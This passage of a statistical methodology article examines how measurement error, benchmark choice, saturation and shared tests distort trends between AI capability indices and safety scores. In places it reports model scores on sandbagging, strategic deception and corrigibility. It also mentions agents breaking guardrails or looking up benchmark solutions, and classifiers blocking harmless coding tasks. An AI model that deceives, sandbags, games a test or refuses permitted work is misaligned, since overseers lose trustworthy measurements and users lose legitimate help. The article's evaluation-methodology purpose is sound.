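where var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. In the example λ is 25/(25 + 16) = 0.61, and 2 × 0.61 = 1.2. The correlation shrinks by the square root of λ, here from 1 to 0.78.

Errors in the index flatten the slope more when they are large compared with the real differences between models. If the errors have a standard deviation of 4 index points and the models' true capabilities have a standard deviation of 8, the slope shrinks to λ = 64/(64 + 16) = 0.8 of its true value. For a panel of frontier models whose capabilities have a standard deviation of 3, λ is 9/(9 + 16) = 0.36, so the slope is underestimated by nearly two thirds.

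An error of 4 points is realistic for some small models from 2023 but too large for recent ones. In Epoch AI's table as of September 2026, the 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, then the highest-ranked model, ran from 159.3 to 165.8. Dividing the interval's width by 3.3 gives a standard error of about 2 points. For the ten highest-scoring models released in June and July 2026, the typical error was about 1.5 points, and the scores had a standard deviation of about 3.

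| Panel | λ with an error of 1.5 points | λ with an error of 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| Broad (standard deviation 8) | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Frontier only (standard deviation 3) | 0.80 | 0.36 |

Based on Epoch AI's figures, measurement error should reduce the slope of a frontier-only trend by about a fifth. The reduction could be smaller, because some of the error is shared across models. If the whole scale above 150 is stretched, for example, the scores of the strongest models all move together, and their correlation with a safety score hardly changes. The reduction could also be larger, because the intervals leave out any error in the formula.

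Researchers can correct the slope by dividing it by λ if they have a decent estimate of the error, but this also increases the uncertainty. With λ at 0.36, both the slope and its margin of error become 2.8 times as large. Averaging the correlation over draws from the Bayesian fit doesn't correct the attenuation. With flat priors, each draw scatters around an estimate that already contains error, so the average correlation across draws is, if anything, more attenuated than the correlation with the published scores.

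A narrow range of capability weakens the correlation even when the index is perfectly accurate. Suppose a safety score rises by one percentage point per ECI point, and the scores of equally capable models vary with a standard deviation of about 8 points for other reasons, such as how their developers trained them. In a panel with a standard deviation of 8 ECI points, the correlation is 0.71. In a panel with a standard deviation of 3, it is 0.35, although the slope is still 1. A strong correlation among all models and a weak one among frontier models may therefore reflect the same relationship. Comparing the slopes, after allowing for attenuation, is a better way to check whether the relationship differs.

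Panels of frontier models are also small. If the true correlation is 0.35, the correlation in a sample of ten models will fall between about −0.36 and 0.80 in 95% of cases. Small errors can also change the rankings. In Lee's figures, the three leading models scored 166, 164 and 162 when GPT-6 Astra came out. With independent errors of 1.5 points, a true gap of two points would appear reversed about one time in six. We should therefore expect many comparisons of frontier models to show no clear trend even when a moderate one exists.

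Saturation can also make a trend look steeper. In the example with faulty questions, the formula reduced an 11-point ECI gap to 5 points. If the two models differed in honesty by 10 percentage points, the slope between them would appear to be about 2 percentage points per ECI point instead of 0.9. Random error in the index flattens the trend line, but a hidden ceiling bunches the strongest models together and steepens the right-hand end, so not every flaw in the index understates the trend.

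### When the safety test saturates

The safety benchmark on the vertical axis can also saturate. If nearly every model refuses nearly every harmful request in a test, the trend will be almost flat however much the models' tendencies differ.

The next table uses the same five invented models, with index scores from 120 to 160. In this example, their tendency to refuse harmful requests strengthens steadily from A to E. One test uses blunt requests that almost any model turns down. The other uses long conversations in which a persistent user offers plausible excuses. Scores on both tests follow the same S-shaped curve as scores on a capability benchmark, with a slope of 1, and the tests differ only in difficulty.

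| Model | Capability index | Refuses blunt requests (%) | Refuses under sustained pressure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 95.3 | 12 |
| B | 130 | 98.2 | 27 |
| C | 140 | 99.3 | 50 |
| D | 150 | 99.8 | 73 |
| E | 160 | 99.9 | 88 |

For every ten index points, the refusal rate rises by about 20 percentage points on the hard test but only 1 percentage point on the easy one. Someone who saw only the easy test's results might conclude that capability is almost unrelated to refusal, or that progress stopped after model C.

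Rates near 100% also hide differences that matter in practice. Model C complies with about 7 blunt requests in 1,000 and model E with about 1. Both refuse more than 99% of the time, but seven times as many failures is a big difference for a product with a million users. A small test won't detect that difference. A model that complies with 2% of harmful requests has a 13% chance of a perfect record over 100 requests, and one that complies with 0.2% has an 82% chance. When a model refuses all 100, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

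Real tests show the same bunching. Petrova and Burden scored 24 models on 37 behaviors, and some of the averages were close to the maximum of 5. The average was 4.83 for both sandbagging (hiding one's abilities) and evaluation awareness (recognizing that one is probably being tested), and 4.65 for harmful content. In 27 of the 904 scenarios, every model got the same score. Petrova and Burden suggest that current models may handle these situations reliably, or that the scenarios may be too easy to separate the best models.

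Other behaviors in the same study separated the models well. Scores for protecting privacy averaged 2.56 and ranged from 1.22 to 5.00. Scores for strategic deception averaged 2.96, with more than 3.6 points between the best and worst models. A trend line has room to rise or fall on these behaviors but little room on sandbagging, where the average score was 0.17 points short of perfect.

This makes it risky to compare slopes between behaviors. In Petrova and Burden's results, the best and worst models were 0.80 points apart on corrigibility (accepting correction and oversight) and 2.46 points apart on avoiding manipulation. Corrigibility was also the easiest category, with an average of 4.24. If its trend against capability were flatter, that could mean that corrigibility depends less on capability, or only that the scenarios were easier. Correlations between behaviors are also hard to interpret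 for this reason. Strategic deception closely followed the study's general alignment score, with a loading (a correlation with the shared factor) of 0.96, while sandbagging had a loading of 0.23. Sandbagging may be a separate trait, but a test on which nearly all models score 4.8 would produce a low loading even if it were not.

Statistical adjustments help only partly. Plotting the log-odds of refusal instead of the percentage would recover the steady increase from A to E in the invented table, because it undoes the bend in the curve. But with real data from 100 requests per model, several of the five models would probably have no failures, and the log-odds of a perfect record are infinite. The analyst would then have to choose where to clip the scores and would run into the same problem as the ECI.

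A harder test of the same behavior is more informative. If the trend line stays flat when models fail between, say, 10% and 90% of the time, the models probably behave alike. If a slope appears, the first test was too easy. A test can also be too hard. If an attack works on every model, the line is flat at the bottom of the graph, and we learn just as little about which model is safer.

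## How the choice of benchmarks changes the index and the trend

Adding a benchmark to an index gives more weight to the skill it tests, even when nobody sets weights explicitly. Suppose model A scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in coding, while model B scores 60 in mathematics and 85 in coding. With one test of each, A averages 75 and B averages 72.5. If someone enters the two halves of the coding test separately, and each model keeps its coding score on both, A's average drops to 70 and B's rises to 76.7.

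Now suppose A misbehaves in 10% of safety tests and B in 20%. A scores higher on the first index, so misbehavior falls with capability, by 4 percentage points per index point. B scores higher on the second, so misbehavior rises by 1.5 percentage points per index point, even though the models and their behavior are the same.

The order flips once coding makes up more than 6/11 (about 55%) of the index. Coding weights of 50% and 60% could both be defended, but they would give opposite safety trends.

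### Weights that nobody chose

Calculating the weights from the data doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier example of a principal component, math and coding correlated at 0.8 and writing correlated at only 0.2 with each, so writing got a weight of 0.30. The squared weights add up to 1, so writing accounted for 9% of the total. If we add a second writing test that correlates at 0.8 with the first and at 0.2 with the other two, all four tests get a weight of 0.5, and the two writing tests together account for half of the total.

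Similarly, Epoch AI's data for the ECI include FrontierMath as two benchmarks, one for Tiers 1–3 and one for the harder Tier 4. The split makes sense because the two parts are useful for models of different strength, but it also gives advanced mathematics two entries.

Other organizations set their weights openly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, weights knowledge work, coding, science and general ability at 25% each in its Intelligence Index. *GDPx*, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 domains, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that they picked domains where they expect frontier models to matter most, and left out government and real estate. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall in their results despite being weak at software engineering.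 It might well have ranked lower on an index made up mostly of coding tests.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, which added two benchmarks, upgraded three and removed three. The lead of the best model over the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download, or soon will be able to) grew from 3 points in version 4.3 to 12 points. Part of this increase arose because the new tests spread models out more in general. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's lowest and highest effort settings, for example, grew from 20 points to 29. But the open-weight gap quadrupled, so the new tests must also suit open-weight models less well. If the open-weight model misbehaved 12 percentage points more often than the leader, the change of version alone would have reduced the slope between the two from 4 percentage points per index point to 1.

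Claude Opus 5.5 leads three of the nine tests in version 5, and five other models lead the remaining six. Any of these six models could therefore come first if a test it leads had enough weight.

### Domain scores among real models

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 show the same reversal as models A and B. Astra leads on the general ECI (166 to 164), while Fable leads in software engineering (167 to 164). Lee also gives Astra a score of 170 in mathematics. Whichever model behaves better in a safety test, a line through their two safety results will rise with capability on one of the general and software engineering indices and fall on the other.

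These domain scores are versions of the ECI that use only the benchmarks from one field. Epoch AI puts them on the same scale as the general index, so a model with a general ECI of 155 and a math score of 160 does as well on math benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 160. Because the scores compare models with each other, Astra's 170 in mathematics and 164 in programming mean that its lead over other models is bigger in mathematics, not that mathematics is easier for it than programming.

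With more than two models, reweighting has less room to reverse a trend. Suppose we standardize both skills and give coding a weight of w and mathematics a weight of 1 − w. The correlation between this index and a safety score then has the same sign as

(1 − w) · r_M + w · r_C,

where r_M and r_C are the safety score's correlations with mathematics and coding alone. Changing the weights can reverse the trend only if r_M and r_C have opposite signs. They also can't differ by more than √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between mathematics and coding across the panel. For two models with opposite strengths, r is −1 and the limit is 2, which allows one correlation to be −1 and the other +1.

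In real panels, models that are good at mathematics are usually good at coding too. Suppose each skill score is the model's general ability plus a separate strength or weakness with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points, roughly the size of the gaps in Lee's figures. This table uses the broad and frontier-only panels from the previous section.

| Panel | Correlation between the skills | Largest possible difference between r_M and r_C |
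|---|---|---|
| Broad (standard deviation of general ability 8) | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Frontier only (standard deviation 3) | 0.50 | 1.00 |

If honesty has a correlation of 0.6 with mathematics in the broad panel, its correlation with coding must be at least 0.1, so no mix of the two skills will produce a negative trend. In the frontier panel, with the same correlation for mathematics, the correlation with coding could be as low as −0.4. The choice of benchmarks therefore matters most for frontier models, where measurement error is also a bigger problem.

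### When a company's strengths line up with its models' behavior

Models' strengths and weaknesses in different domains follow patterns. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the domain scores of Anthropic's Claude models with their general ECI scores. In most generations, the models did better in software engineering than their general ECI would suggest. They have underperformed in math, but that gap may be closing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both had math scores within a point of their general ECI.

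A consistent pattern like this can make safety appear to change with capability when it doesn't. For example, two companies might each have three models that score 150, 155 and 160 on a balanced index. The first company's models misbehave in 10% of tests and the second's in 20%, regardless of capability. Researchers call such a gap in safety behavior between companies' equally capable models a developer effect. On the balanced index, the correlation between capability and misbehavior is zero.

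Suppose the first company specializes in coding, so an index with more coding tests scores all its models 3 points higher and the second company's models 3 points lower.

| Index | First company's models (10% misbehavior) | Second company's models (20% misbehavior) | Correlation of capability with misbehavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 150, 155, 160 | 150, 155, 160 | 0 |
| More coding | 153, 158, 163 | 147, 152, 157 | −0.59 |
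| More mathematics | 147, 152, 157 | 153, 158, 163 | +0.59 |

Capability appears to make models safer in the second row and less safe in the third. Testing more models from the same two companies wouldn't resolve this contradiction, because every new model would have the same tilt. Fitting a separate line for each company would resolve it, because the trend within each company is flat on all three indices.

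### One ability or several

How much the choice of benchmarks matters depends on whether capability is a single ability. If every benchmark measured the same underlying ability, apart from noise, any large and varied set of them would rank the models in about the same order. Ho and colleagues write that it is "of course not the case" that a single number fully captures capability, but they used one to see whether the simplest approach would give informative results.

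Even on the benchmarks with the most data, where the index explained 81% of the variance, its errors for individual models were sizable. On a benchmark where scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the typical error would be about 11 points. The index is still often a better predictor than a single benchmark. When Ho and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, to predict the time horizons of models held back from the fit, the predictions were worse than guessing the average. The same happened with LiveBench, which covers several subjects.

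The index's prediction errors also differ by company. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which includes images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic optimizes its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for tasks with images. For a safety trend, this pattern matters more than the overall fit, because an index can predict most benchmark scores well and still favor one company's models, as in the example with two companies.

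*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, published by Epoch AI, presents Burnham's principal component analysis of the ECI data. The first component, general capability, captured about half of the variance, and its weights were all positive and fairly similar. Even random numbers produce a largest component, so Burnham compared the results with components from random data of the same shape. The second component was borderline significant, and the rest looked like noise.

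The second component had positive weights on tests where a model works as an agent, such as carrying out office tasks or operating a computer, and negative weights on video understanding and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham couldn't interpret this combination until a colleague said, "it's Claude." Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on this component, and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest.

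One might expect a single general ability to explain more than about half the variance, but the figure depends on the data. Burnham used only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in missing scores with estimates from the five most similar models. Filling them in this way may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Studies of older models have found different numbers of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two studies from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić found a single general factor. A factor is an unobserved trait that would explain why scores on several tests rise and fall together. The blog attributes the disagreement partly to coverage, because a study can't discover an ability that none of its tests require. Psychologists needed decades to assemble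 tests that covered most of human intelligence, and AI may need a different set.

The choice of models can also change how many abilities the benchmarks appear to measure. Suppose ten tests each measure general ability plus a separate skill with a standard deviation of 3 points. In a panel of models where general ability has a standard deviation of 8, the first component captures 89% of the variance. In a panel of frontier models where it has a standard deviation of 3, the first component captures 55%. A researcher would probably report one ability from the first panel but might report several from the second, even though the tests measure the same abilities in both.

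*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* separates four skills. The axis for older question answering lacks results from recent models and may partly reflect when a model came out. So there is decent evidence that capability has more than one dimension, but no agreement on how many there are or what they are.

Burnham suggests two explanations for the strong first component. In a "deep" world, one ability underlies tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but they rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on each separately. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the Claude component as a bit of evidence for the contingent world, and thinks the large sums developers spend on specialized training data are stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

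The distinction matters for predicting behavior from capability. In a deep world, a correlation between capability and honesty could reflect something about capable systems in general. In a contingent world, it could mean only that the companies that paid for better coding and mathematics also paid for more honesty, and a company that didn't might build an equally capable model that lies. One possible test is to find an unusual skill that no developer had trained for and check whether it still follows the general component. Burnham points out that outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so it is hard to know which skills are unusual for a model.

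### Scores that move without new tests

Because Epoch AI estimates all model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, new results for one model can change another model's score. Suppose an older model scored 20% on a hard benchmark with a slope of 0.2, which puts the model about 7 ECI points below the benchmark's difficulty. If results from newer models then raise the estimated difficulty by 4 points, the capability implied by the older model's 20% also rises by 4 points. If the benchmark supplies a quarter of the information about the older model, that model's index score rises by about one point.

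Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's article about GPT-6 Astra, but 166 in the October 23, 2026 issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, by Mantell and Stewart. Astra went from 166 to 169. The scores are rounded, so Fable 5.1's actual rise was between one and three points. Neither publication explains the changes. Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian model is an unlikely cause, since Bogaart and colleagues described it as new on November 11, almost three weeks after the higher scores appeared. More likely, Epoch AI had added results for these two recent models, or refitted the index after adding results for others.

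A change of two or three points is small next to the 14 points the frontier gains in a year, and it causes problems mainly when someone mixes versions. Astra leads Fable 5.1 by two points in the older figures and by three in the newer ones. A researcher who took Fable 5.1's score from the article and Astra's from the newsletter would calculate a five-point lead and a much too shallow slope between the two models.

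The switch to the Bayesian model itself moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. The Bayesian model also gives a 99% probability that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1, but this applies only to general capability as the ECI's benchmarks define it. It doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks, and in Lee's figures Fable 5.1 was ahead in software engineering.

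The rules for inclusion change as well. According to an earlier version of its *Epoch Capabilities Index* page, Epoch AI required a model to have results on two benchmarks in a field to receive a domain score. It now also requires the model to score between 5% and 95% on at least two of them. This should make domain scores less noisy, but a model that met the old rule may not meet the new one, so the set of models in a safety study could change even if every score stayed the same.

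### Selective reporting and models tuned to the tests

Developers choose which results to publish and have a reason to prefer the good ones. Suppose a developer tests a model on eight benchmarks, and the resulting capability estimates vary around the true value with a standard deviation of 4 ECI points. If the developer publishes only the best four, their average will be about 2.9 points too high. With all eight, the errors would cancel out on average.

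Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick favorable results to report. It runs many tests itself and collects others from independent leaderboards, which publish both good and bad results. That should reduce the bias for recent models. For older benchmarks, the index relies more on developers' own reports.

If every company inflated its models' index scores by the same amount, the slope of the trend would stay the same. Uneven inflation is more harmful because it can change the slope. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune them to benchmarks more aggressively, which would make these models look closer to the frontier than they are. Suppose a closed model with an index score of 160 misbehaves in 10% of tests and an open-weight model at 150 misbehaves in 20%. Misbehavior then falls by one percentage point per index point. If tuning raises the open-weight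 model's score to 155, the apparent drop doubles to two percentage points per index point, even though neither model's behavior has changed.

Private tests make it harder to tune models to the benchmark. In version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, tests with private questions or withheld answers carry 60% of the weight. The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in that version, but the new tests also differ from the old ones in subject and difficulty, so the comparison can't show how much of the change is due to tuning.

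Some benchmarks are bad. In October 2026, Epoch AI launched an auditing program called Benchmark Reviews. Stewart, in the newsletter's October 8 issue, describes it as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. In an update later that month covering eight benchmarks, Epoch AI graded one as Verified and three as Flawed, and could not reach a verdict on the other four because too little information about them had been published. These eight are only a few of the benchmarks in use and may not be typical, but anyone studying a safety trend could refit the index without the flawed ones and see whether the result changes.

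### Checking whether a trend survives

The simplest check is to drop one benchmark at a time, recompute the index and correlate it with the safety score again. The next table uses the same five invented models, with index scores from 120 to 160. Here the index is the average of four test scores, each already converted to the same scale.

| Model | Math | Coding | Science | Vision | Index | Admits failure (%) |
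|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 116 | 128 | 120 | 116 | 120 | 50 |
| B | 138 | 118 | 132 | 132 | 130 | 40 |
| C | 134 | 152 | 138 | 136 | 140 | 70 |
| D | 162 | 140 | 148 | 150 | 150 | 60 |
| E | 156 | 168 | 158 | 158 | 160 | 80 |

| Horizontal axis | Correlation with admitting failure |
|---|---|
| All four tests | 0.80 |
| Without science | 0.81 |
| Without vision | 0.83 |
| Without math | 0.89 |
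| Without coding | 0.64 |
| Coding counted twice | 0.88 |
| Coding alone | 1.00 |
| Math alone | 0.46 |

The trend is positive on every test, but its strength depends heavily on coding. Among these models, honesty correlates almost perfectly with coding ability, and including the other three tests in the index mostly weakens the correlation. "More capable models are more honest" is therefore a poor summary of these data. Something about coding may encourage honesty, or the companies whose models code best may also do the most safety training.

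Dropping one benchmark at a time can fail to show how much the index depends on a skill when two benchmarks test nearly the same thing. If FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3 are removed, Tier 4 remains, and the index is still weighted toward advanced mathematics. A better check also drops related benchmarks together.

Drawing random subsets is a broader check. There are about 270 billion ways to choose 20 of the 41 benchmarks, so a researcher would draw perhaps a thousand, refit the index for each and record the correlation. If the correlation ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, the choice of benchmarks would hardly matter. If it were negative in a third of the draws, the published sign would depend partly on which benchmarks happened to be included. Ho and colleagues released their code, and since the original fit takes several seconds at most, a thousand refits would take an hour or two.

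Some models will have too few scores in a given random subset to get an index value, so the set of models may change from draw to draw, and the researcher should compare results on the same models. An index from half the benchmarks is also noisier, which shrinks the correlation toward zero. A somewhat weaker correlation is therefore normal, but a change of sign deserves more attention. Random subsets also can't correct for a skill that none of the benchmarks measures adequately.

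Researchers can use Epoch AI's domain scores as alternative axes or design their own variants in its online explorer. The cybersecurity score might be the most relevant for a study of how models respond to hacking requests, but Mantell and Stewart warn that some models' cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests. Scores based on fewer tests are noisier, so a weaker correlation on a domain axis may just be the result of that noise.

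With so many possible axes, researchers can easily pick the one with the most striking trend. They can guard against this by choosing the main axis before seeing the safety results and reporting the others too. They should also keep a dated copy of the index scores they used. Epoch AI does this in its analysis of frontier progress, where it dates its ECI data September 1, 2026 and offers the exact figures for download.

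## When the same evaluations appear on both axes

A safety score will correlate with a capability index that includes it. Statisticians call this a part-whole correlation. It appears even when the behavior is unrelated to capability, because doing well on the safety test itself slightly raises a model's index score.

### How much correlation the overlap creates

Suppose an index is the plain average of k unrelated tests, each standardized to a variance of 1. The average then has a variance of 1/k and a standard deviation of 1/√k. The covariance of one test with the index (the average product of their deviations from the mean) is also 1/k, because the only part of the index that moves with the test is the test itself. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

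(1/k) / (1 × 1/√k) = 1/√k.

The correlation is 0.41 for an index of six tests and 0.16 for an index of 38. Readers could easily mistake a correlation of 0.41 for evidence that capability predicts safety behavior.

Real benchmarks do correlate with each other. If every pair correlates at ρ, each test's correlation with the full index is

√((1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k),

and its correlation with an index of only the other k − 1 tests is

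ρ√((k − 1)/(1 + (k − 2)ρ)).

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, which is a reasonable value for ρ. The table also covers a mixed case, where the capability tests correlate at 0.73 with each other but the safety test is unrelated to them.

| Tests in the index | All unrelated | Only the safety test unrelated | All correlated at 0.73 | All correlated at 0.73, shared test left out |
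|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 38 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

When a capability index includes the safety test it is compared with, part of their correlation is circular. That part is the excess over the test's correlation with an index that omits the test. The test's covariance with the full index has two terms, one from the other tests and one from the test's perfect correlation with itself. The second term is present however the models behave, so it isn't evidence of how behavior relates to capability. With six tests that all correlate at 0.73, the excess is only 0.06. If the safety test is instead uncorrelated with the other five, its correlation with the full index is 0.22, and all of that is circular.

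So the overlap is most misleading when the true relationship is weak, and it can even hide a negative one. If a safety score correlates at −0.2 with the average of five capability tests, adding that score to the index as a sixth test raises the correlation to about +0.03.

A safety score that averages several tests can share only some of them with the capability index. If the tests are unrelated and the safety score's j tests include c of the index's k tests, the correlation between the score and the index is c/√(jk). For example, a five-test safety score and a ten-test index that share one test have a correlation of 0.14.

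The ECI isn't a plain average, and a large number of benchmarks offers less protection than the bottom row suggests. Ho and colleagues used 38 benchmarks but had only about seven scores per model, so a single benchmark can substantially affect a model's position. The row for six tests may be the better guide.

### Shared ingredients in real indices

For much of the life of its first Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly downloadable models, ranked models by their average score on six tests. One of these was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, so anyone who plotted TruthfulQA against the average was plotting it partly against itself. Hugging Face replaced all six tests in 2024.

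A current example is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether models guess when they don't know the answer. It gave each model 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, without internet access or other tools. The questions had short, exact answers, such as a date or a number. Models were instructed to answer only if they were confident, because declining was better than being wrong. Another AI model then graded each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

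With c, p, i and a as the numbers of answers in those four groups, the test produces three scores:

- Accuracy is c/(c + p + i + a), the share of all questions the model gets right.
- The hallucination rate is i/(p + i + a), the share of questions it answers wrongly among those it doesn't get fully right.
- The Omniscience Index is 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a), which subtracts a point for every wrong answer and ignores abstentions.

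Suppose two models each get 40 of 100 questions right and 5 partially right. The first gets 45 wrong and declines 10, and the second gets 15 wrong and declines 40. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but their hallucination rates are 75% and 25%, and their Omniscience Index scores are −5 and +25. Accuracy measures knowledge, which is an ability. The hallucination rate is much closer to safety behavior, since it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer. The Omniscience Index combines the two. A model that declined every question would score 0 on the index, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in the original test.

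Jackson and colleagues plotted the Omniscience Index against Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and concluded that high overall intelligence does not consistently come with factual reliability. The Intelligence Index then consisted of ten other tests, so the two indices shared no evaluations. Artificial Analysis later added AA-Omniscience to the Intelligence Index. According to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, accuracy and the hallucination rate each had a weight of 6.25% in version 4. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the weights to 8% for accuracy and 4% for not hallucinating, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now lists 10% and 5%. The company still publishes a chart of AA-Omniscience against the Intelligence Index, although AA-Omniscience now counts toward both axes.

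Even a 5% weight can create a noticeable correlation, depending on how much the scores vary. If hallucination rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a 5% weight makes them contribute a standard deviation of one point to the index. In a broad panel where the rest of the index has a standard deviation of 10 points, the overlap alone creates a correlation of 0.10 between the non-hallucination rate and the index. In a frontier panel where the rest has a standard deviation of 3 points, the correlation is 0.32.

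Two other tests in the same index include behavior in their scoring rules. In AutomationBench-AA, models complete office workflows across simulated business apps, and a task scores zero if the model breaks a guardrail, meaning it changes something it was supposed to leave intact. A model that completes every objective but breaks a guardrail in 30% of tasks scores 70%, while a more careful model that completes 75% of the objectives scores 75%. FrontierCode, a coding test, gives zero to any attempt that a scanner flags for looking up the solution. These rules make sense for measuring useful work, but they give the more careful or honest model a higher capability score, so a study of careless or cheating agents would partly measure behavior on both axes.

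The ECI overlaps mainly with tests of dangerous ability. Ho and colleagues included Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking challenges. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in a later version of the index, including Cybench and ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write working exploits for known flaws in a web browser's JavaScript engine. A plot of Cybench scores against the ECI is therefore circular. It also shows only how dangerous a model could be if misused, because a model that solves all 40 challenges might still refuse to help a criminal.

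For Cybench, the circular part is probably small. Hacking ability is likely to rise with general ability anyway, as in the two right-hand columns of the table. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) also reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates the test, so Cybench can hardly separate the newest models on the index. The problem is bigger with Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, which adds 34 cybersecurity benchmarks to the fit. A researcher who plots a result from one of those benchmarks against that index is mostly comparing cybersecurity benchmarks with each other.

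The list of 59 benchmarks also includes METR Time Horizons, from the research organization METR. Ho and colleagues used these time horizons as an outside check on their index. Their result stands because the index didn't include time horizons in 2025, but repeating the check with the current ECI would be partly circular. Petrova and Burden's pressure scenarios aren't among the 59, so the correlation they found with the ECI doesn't come from a shared benchmark.

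### When refusals lower the capability score

Safety behavior can also affect a model's capability score when the model refuses to answer benchmark questions. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes in the guide to its testing software that a refusal typically scores zero, so it looks the same as a real failure. A cautious model can therefore appear less capable than it is.

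The best-documented case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, but separate filters called classifiers screened each prompt for sensitive topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier flagged a prompt, the system either refused it or passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports how the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 under each approach. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its rank from second to 94th.

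On a benchmark like this with four answer options and a slope of 0.1, the ECI formula would convert that drop into a loss of about 27 points of capability, equal to almost two years of frontier progress. The effect on a whole index can be much smaller. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of its questions were about the flagged subjects.

Anthropic later added a stricter cybersecurity classifier, which comes close to a controlled experiment. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, roughly ten points below its June result. Scores on professional-services tasks barely changed. The new classifier flagged more harmless coding requests, and flagged requests went to Opus 4.8. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a more extreme example, in which Fable 5's classifiers blocked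 the tasks in ProgramBench, a benchmark on which Mythos 5 scored between 84% and 93%.

A second model can instead answer the refused questions, but the score then reflects both models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, Opus 4.8 took over on about 8% of tasks across the Intelligence Index and on 9% of AA-Omniscience questions. On a plot of hallucination against the index, Opus 4.8's answers would therefore affect both of Fable 5's coordinates.

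Refusals can lower a model's index score and make safety appear to fall as capability rises. Including a safety test in the index usually has the opposite effect. Suppose strictness and true capability are unrelated, and a model one standard deviation stricter than average loses 1.5 index points to refusals. The correlation between strictness and the index is then −0.18 in a broad panel, where true capability has a standard deviation of 8, and −0.45 in a frontier panel, where it has a standard deviation of 3. Someone who saw the frontier correlation might conclude that the most capable models are the most willing to help with harmful requests.

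Some refusals are also hard to spot because they come in the middle of a task. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that on most of the company's biology benchmarks, the majority of refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In these cases, the model had typically already run four commands. If the testing software records only the final result, these refusals may look like unfinished tasks.

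### Shared graders, software and settings

Two scores can also correlate because the same people measured them in the same way, even if the tests share no questions. Suppose one AI model grades both the capability test and the safety test, and it gives higher marks to confident, well-organized answers. Models that write in this style will do better on both axes. If this effect accounts for a tenth of the variance in each score, and the scores are otherwise unrelated, their correlation will be 0.1.

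Artificial Analysis used three different models to grade Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions), a test of reasoning over long documents, and AA-Omniscience. In August, it moved all three to a single grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, chosen for its strong agreement with human judgment (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most models' index scores changed by less than a point. The largest change was 2.7 points, and part of that may be due to a new version of a banking benchmark in the same update.

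These small changes suggest that the choice of grader doesn't matter much for questions with short factual answers, since writing style doesn't affect whether a date is correct. A grader's preferences can affect the score more when it rates a long conversation from 1 to 5 for honesty or manipulation, as many safety tests require, so the August figures are weak evidence about those tests.

Shared testing software can have a similar effect. If the program used for both capability and safety tests cuts off long answers or mishandles a model's requests to use a tool, the model may fail capability tasks and also safety tasks that require it to report a problem. A researcher might then mistake the software fault for a link between capability and safety.

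Reasoning effort needs different treatment. Many models have settings that control how long they think before answering, and some panels list each setting separately. Jackson and colleagues, for example, report separate results for GPT-5 at high and minimal effort. More thinking usually raises capability scores and may also change behavior, so a trend across such a panel may partly reflect the effect of longer thinking within a single model. That effect is real, but it doesn't show whether more capable models behave better in general.

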